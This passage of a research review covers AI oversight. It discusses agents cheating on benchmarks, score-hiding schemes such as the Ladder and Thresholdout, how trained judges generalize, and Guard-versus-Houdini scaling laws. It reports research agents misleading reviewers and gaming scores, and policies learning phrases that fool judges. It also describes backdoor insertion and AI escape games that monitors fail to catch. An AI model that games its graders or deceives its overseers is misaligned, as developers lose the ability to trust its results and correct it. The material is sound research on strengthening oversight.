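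The researchers identified 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer (some cases fall into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The best method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

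These results suggest that tighter isolation works, but they aren't directly comparable with the first study, which used a different task and an older model. The 2.4% also counts only cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also say that the best of roughly 150 scored methods will look better than it is, and isolation can't remove that effect of luck.

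Isolation also means that the developer has to run every submitted model and that the agent can't study which test questions it gets wrong. Monitors need access to the agent's code and logs, because the evidence of cheating is often there and not in the final report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that looked for faults in research agents' work. The judge that read only the transcript agreed with human experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, while the one that could also inspect the code, data and logs reached 0.75. The second judge also followed a more detailed procedure, so the extra access may not account for the entire difference.

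Warnings take little effort to add but are less reliable. An instruction mostly stopped agents from using public labels, but a warning alone did not stop the clinical leaks in a small *LeakBench* trial. Those leaks disappeared when a program checked the agent's choices and reported which principle those choices broke, without naming the forbidden variables.

### Making scores less informative

A grader can also reveal less with each reply. Bertran and colleagues replaced numerical scores with a single bit showing the agent only whether a model had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. This suggests that a research agent can do without most of the information in a precise score.

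One bit is still enough to reveal a label if the agent can submit predictions, since it can change one answer and see whether the result improves. Blum and Hardt's Ladder prevents this by requiring a clear improvement:

1. The grader scores each submission but does not immediately reveal the result.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the grader reveals it in rounded form.
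3. Otherwise, the grader repeats the previous best score.

With a margin of 1 point on a test of 1,000 questions, a submission needs at least 11 more correct answers to get a new score. The agent learns nothing from changing a single answer unless it is already just short of the margin. However, it also learns nothing from a real improvement of half a point. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) proposes a variation that adds noise by scoring a random resample of the test data.

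The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, which for k = 1,000 submissions and n = 1,000 questions is about 0.19, before any constant factor. This is nearly as large as the 20-point gap in the example. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n), so no rule can completely remove the advantage of picking the luckiest of many submissions.

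Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout computes each result on both the training data and a held-out set. If the two values are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the experiment with meaningless variables, this prevented the false 63%. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the size of the held-out set, so twice as much data allows about four times as many uses.

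Thresholdout would be awkward to use for weak-to-strong research because it needs a training result based on true labels, which the experiment withholds. If the agent used the teacher's labels instead, the training and holdout results would often differ, and the budget would soon run out. If the grader kept true training labels and reported results on them, those labels could leak. The threshold also makes scores less precise. In Dwork and colleagues' experiment, a reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points. If the weak teacher and the strong ceiling were 20 points apart, that would be an error of 0.2 in PGR.

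### Testing on fresh data

Less informative scores can't stop an agent from exploiting a pattern that predicts the labels throughout the dataset. Choosing the most common answer in the mathematics task would score well under the Ladder, under Thresholdout and on new questions built in the same way. Researchers need data from a different source, and ideally a different kind of task, to catch this kind of shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely new ones for the final test. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault in their main experiments, and found that improvements from a search on only one did not generalise.

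Having an agent build new datasets saves a lot of work but creates another opportunity for leaks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write benchmarks for other research agents. In one benchmark, notes in the supposedly neutral evidence files gave away the answers, so the models that attempted it scored close to the maximum. An AI reviewer caught the problem by reading the files. The researchers also tested the benchmarks on outside models whose results the agent never saw, to check whether the questions were hard only for particular models. The benchmark that the agent built without human direction was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98%.

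A dataset is also no longer fresh once someone has used it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to pick among the leading methods, so they treated it as validation data for that purpose. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and they did not use its results to choose the method.

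## Which overseers generalize to new questions and stronger models?

Researchers test overseers on the questions and models they have, but need them to work on future ones. Judges trained on known answers lose some accuracy on new questions and on newer models' answers, though they remain far better than untrained judges. Labels for easy cases can help with harder ones, at least when the gap in difficulty is small. Training a policy against the overseer is a much harder test, and an overseer that passes the other tests can still fail it.

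### Four kinds of generalization

Suppose researchers train a judge on solutions to the earlier problem of counting numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| New questions | Count the numbers below 2,000 divisible by neither 3 nor 7 |
| Harder questions | Count the numbers below a million divisible by none of the first ten primes |
| Answers from stronger models | A solution correctly adds back the multiples of 10, but counts 200 multiples of 5 instead of 199 and gets 399 |
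| A policy trained against the judge | The policy has learned that the judge accepts any solution containing the words "checked by two methods" |

A judge that has memorised the answers to its training questions will fail on new ones, even easy ones. A commit-first judge, which solves each problem before comparing answers, can handle new questions until they become too hard for it. A judge that looks for obvious mistakes may do well until it has to judge a stronger model that doesn't make them.

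A judge that does well on a fixed test set can fail when a policy is trained against it, because the policy can learn to make the mistakes the judge misses. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the wrong answers in a test set and misses the 5% that have a particular fault. If training teaches the policy to put that fault in every wrong answer, the judge will catch none of them, even though neither the judge nor the questions have changed.

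Applying a training method to a new task is a separate matter because it involves training new models. Anthropic's researchers did this with their agents' methods.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from one generation of models and tested them on answers from another. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems from DeepScaleR and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On DeepScaleR, the older or smaller models answered 17–26% of questions correctly, and the newer or larger ones 42–50%. These models are now out of date, but developers face the same problem whenever they release a new one.

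Each test showed the judge a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Both came from the same model, so the judge couldn't use differences in style between models to tell which was correct. The judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

The researchers trained three judges on verdicts derived from the known answers, with explanations written by GPT-4o. They used three methods: imitating good explanations, learning to prefer good explanations to bad ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and combining the two. The table shows accuracy on new DeepScaleR questions with the combined method.

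| Judge | Trained on | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing extra | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Nothing extra | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Older answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Newer answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | Nothing extra | 40.8% | 38.0% |
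| Mistral 24B | Older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 24B | Newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across the three methods, every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The untrained judges also did worse on newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.6 points with training and 3.5 without it. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' drop as evidence that trained judges are not future-proof, but both sets of answers were to the same questions, so the newer models' mistakes were probably just harder to spot.

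The gain from retraining is a better measure of how outdated a judge has become. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text attributes the largest gain to the 24-billion-parameter judge, but its table shows that gain for Ministral 8B.) The old labels still gave Mistral 24B about 82% of the improvement that up-to-date labels did, and gave the two smaller judges 76% and 87%.

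On older answers, judges trained on newer answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older ones. A developer can therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one without losing much performance on old models' answers.

Continuing to train the existing judge takes less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues' accuracy figures don't support their conclusion that this removes most of the advantage of training from scratch. With DPO, continued training on newer answers left Ministral 8B at about 55% accuracy on those answers, whereas training from scratch reached 59%. Mistral 24B rose from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% from scratch. The continued run made one pass through the new data instead of three, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

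All these effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points on newer models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters, since MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning.

### Questions the judge has seen before

The same study tested the judges on new answers to questions from their training data. On DeepScaleR, the judges were less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on these familiar ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. Mistral 24B trained on newer answers with the combined method dropped the most, from 81.3% to 71.1%.

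Without training, the same model scored 37.7% and 38.0%, so the unfamiliar questions were not harder. The judge had probably learned some of the answers. Every labelled pair shows which of two final answers is correct, and a judge that remembers the correct one can use it as a reference answer when judging later solutions to the same question, instead of checking their reasoning.

An experimenter who tests a trained judge only on new answers to its training questions will overestimate how well it judges answers to new questions. A policy often sees the same questions many times during training, so a judge trained on those questions could give more accurate rewards. But a developer who has labels for those questions could use an answer checker instead.

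### Labels only for easy cases

People can usually label easy cases reliably even when they can't label hard ones, so an overseer could have ground truth for only the easy cases. This is one of the more realistic ways to divide access because it doesn't require anyone to know the answers to superhuman problems.

An early result was very encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with answers and tested them on harder ones. In one comparison, the easy questions were at high-school level and the hard ones at college level. In another, the easy arithmetic problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

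SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

SGR is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy data, divided by the gain from training on hard data. If an untrained model scores 50% on the hard questions, one trained on easy questions scores 58% and one trained on hard questions scores 60%, SGR is 8/10, or 80%. Measured SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

This measure compares the trained model with its own earlier performance, whereas PGR compares it with a weak teacher. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data could be the better choice when labels for hard questions cost more or contain more errors. They note that people who have PhDs or are studying for them can get up to 40% of specialised physics questions wrong.

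However, these models answered questions rather than judging answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested overseers more directly. It trained reward models to score solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3, then applied them to levels 4 and 5.

The reward models helped choose among solutions. Voting weighted by their scores beat a simple majority vote, and by more on the harder problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model even improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter policy. On programming tasks, a reward model trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7% when used to choose the best of 16 programs.

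The results were much weaker when the reward model's scores became the training reward. In the best run, the policy's overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems of every level. But most of the gain was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, so the policy solved roughly three more of them.

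Even those three can't all be credited to the reward model, because training on easy problems with an answer checker alone reached 15.3% on the hard ones. With another training method, adding hard problems scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%, a loss of 14 problems. The differences of two or three problems could be noise, but the larger loss is less likely to be.

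Sun and colleagues also used labels for hard problems to choose checkpoints. They picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on a labelled validation set that covered all five levels. An overseer with labels only for easy problems would have had to choose by accuracy on those problems, and might have chosen a different checkpoint.

### How far easy labels reach

A later study found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

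1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 88% when ability is two units higher. Fitting the formula to all the results at once estimates both the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties.

One study divided each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. Training only on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

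Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human measures of difficulty. These measures had little relation to which questions models found hard, so a "hard" test set chosen by school grade would include many questions that were easy for a model. Earlier studies also compared only two or three levels of difficulty. Hase and colleagues had themselves seen signs that transfer declines when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is large enough.

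Human difficulty determines which questions people can label, while model difficulty seems to determine how far a model can generalize from those labels. The important cases for oversight are the ones people find hard to label, and some of those may be easy for the model. The older results remain relevant to the cases that are easy for the model, but they give less reason for optimism about problems that are hard for both people and the model.

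Some of the failures may also come from the training itself. The models had already learned to follow instructions, and five passes through a small group of examples could easily harm a capable model. The groups were sometimes small: one dataset of science questions had only 1,170 examples, or 117 per group. Like Hase and colleagues, Kordi and colleagues tested models that answer questions, so their results don't show how a judge trained on easy cases would do across ten levels of difficulty.

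### Near misses and disguised errors

Judging answers to the same question can also become harder when the wrong answers are almost right. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) isolates this effect in a test for judges of computer programs. The judge reads two to five programs written for the same problem and must pick the only one that passes all the tests, without running any of them. Guessing would be right 32% of the time.

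The training data came from weaker models, and the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. All the evaluation problems were new to the judge. One set kept everything else the same, and each of the others changed one further thing:

- Stronger models wrote the programs.
- The wrong programs passed 70–90% of the tests.
- The researchers edited the programs to exploit known biases of AI judges, making wrong ones look better and correct ones look worse.

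The best way to train a judge depended on which programs it had to judge. The full reinforcement learning method, in which the judge learns from its own latest attempts, was worth its cost only for getting the highest accuracy on stronger models' programs and on disguised ones. For nearly correct programs, it had no advantage after accounting for cost. A cheaper method, in which the judge learned from a fixed set of examples, came close to the full method overall, at less than a fifth of the cost for the largest judge.

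This supports measuring each kind of generalization separately, since a change in training can improve one and not another. The disguised programs are a milder test than training a policy against the judge, because Venkatkrishna and colleagues chose the edits in advance, whereas a policy can keep searching until it finds something that fools the judge.

### A smaller gap between training and validation

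In their 2026 experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues compared the policy's reward on training questions with its reward on validation questions. The gap was much larger for RLVR, where an answer checker sets the reward, than for training with a model as judge, both with and without a critic.

A small gap between training and validation reward usually suggests that a model has learned something general instead of memorising its training data, but here the interpretation depends on what the reward measures. Under RLVR, the reward is essentially accuracy, so a gap shows that the policy is better at mathematics on familiar questions. When a model is the judge, the reward measures that judge's approval. A policy that learns a phrase the judge always accepts will do equally well on training and validation questions, so there will be no gap.

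RLVR had the larger gap but also the highest peak accuracy on validation questions, so a developer who chose a method for its smaller gap would have rejected the one from which the model learned the most mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues say in the main text that they don't understand the difference, but in an appendix they offer a tentative explanation based on a run with a fifth of the training data. In that run, the reward gap widened a lot under RLVR but only a little with the judge. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions. The policy trained with the judge also became less accurate on validation questions with less data, and its small reward gap would have hidden much of this loss.

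Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, so exploitation can't easily explain the small gap there. The critic may have helped keep the gap small, because it gets better at attacking solutions as the policy gets better at its training questions. Debate training was also slower, which gave the policy less time to memorise. Kenton and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

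### When the overseen model pulls ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than the overseer. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and played many models against each other in four games:

| Game | What the Guard must do | How skill changed with general ability |
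|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | Rose for both, faster for the Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rose for the Guard, flat for the Houdini |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Rose for both, faster for the Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Rose for the Guard, mostly flat for the Houdini |

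They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

This is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role.

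The lines predict that when the target model is 400 general points ahead of the first trusted overseer, the Guard would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often with larger gaps. Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so a 51.7% success rate provides almost no oversight.

These figures already include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step must succeed. Suppose a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls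 to 56%. Nesting therefore helps only a little in this case. If the Houdini has the advantage even against an equally capable Guard, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from the fitted lines instead of measuring them in chains of models. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The models are old, Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like, and models told to deceive may behave differently from models that have learned to deceive.

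The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the exact percentages. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Houdini did little better, so the Guard's quality mattered more than the capability gap between the two. Wang's small judge-hacking experiments suggested the same. The pattern didn't hold in Backdoor Code, where more capable models did better, mainly because they were better at producing a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no less likely to be caught.

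The ratings describe oversight of stronger models, but none of these models trained against its Guard, so the ratings may be too optimistic about a strong model that has had thousands of attempts to learn what a particular Guard misses.

### What researchers have tested

The table compares ways of dividing access to the truth. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies discussed so far tests directly.

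| Who has the truth | New questions | Harder questions | Stronger models' answers | A policy trained against the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker, for every question | Needs the new answers | Needs the new answers | – | Highest accuracy for Kenton and colleagues |
| Judge, from labelled verdicts during its training | Up to 10 points worse than on familiar questions (Singh and colleagues) | – | Up to 6 points worse than on older models' answers, but far better than without training (Singh and colleagues) | – |
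| Reward model, from easy cases only | Useful on new easy problems (Sun and colleagues) | Helps choose among solutions (Sun and colleagues) | A small reward model improved a larger policy's results (Sun and colleagues) | Tiny gain on hard problems with one training method, a loss with another (Sun and colleagues) |
| Weak teacher, from labels during its training | Student usually beats its teacher (Burns and colleagues) | – | Little of the gap recovered on chess with the weakest teachers (Burns and colleagues) | – |
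| Only the experimenter; the judge works alone | Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets of questions (Singh and colleagues) | – | 3 to 5 points worse than on older models' answers (Singh and colleagues) | The policy learned to fool the judge (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Only the experimenter; the judge hears a critic or debaters | Accuracy stayed near its peak on validation questions (Kenton and colleagues) | – | Close to chance at a 400-point gap, according to fitted lines (Engels and colleagues) | The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic (Kenton and colleagues), but got worse in the MATS team's experiment |
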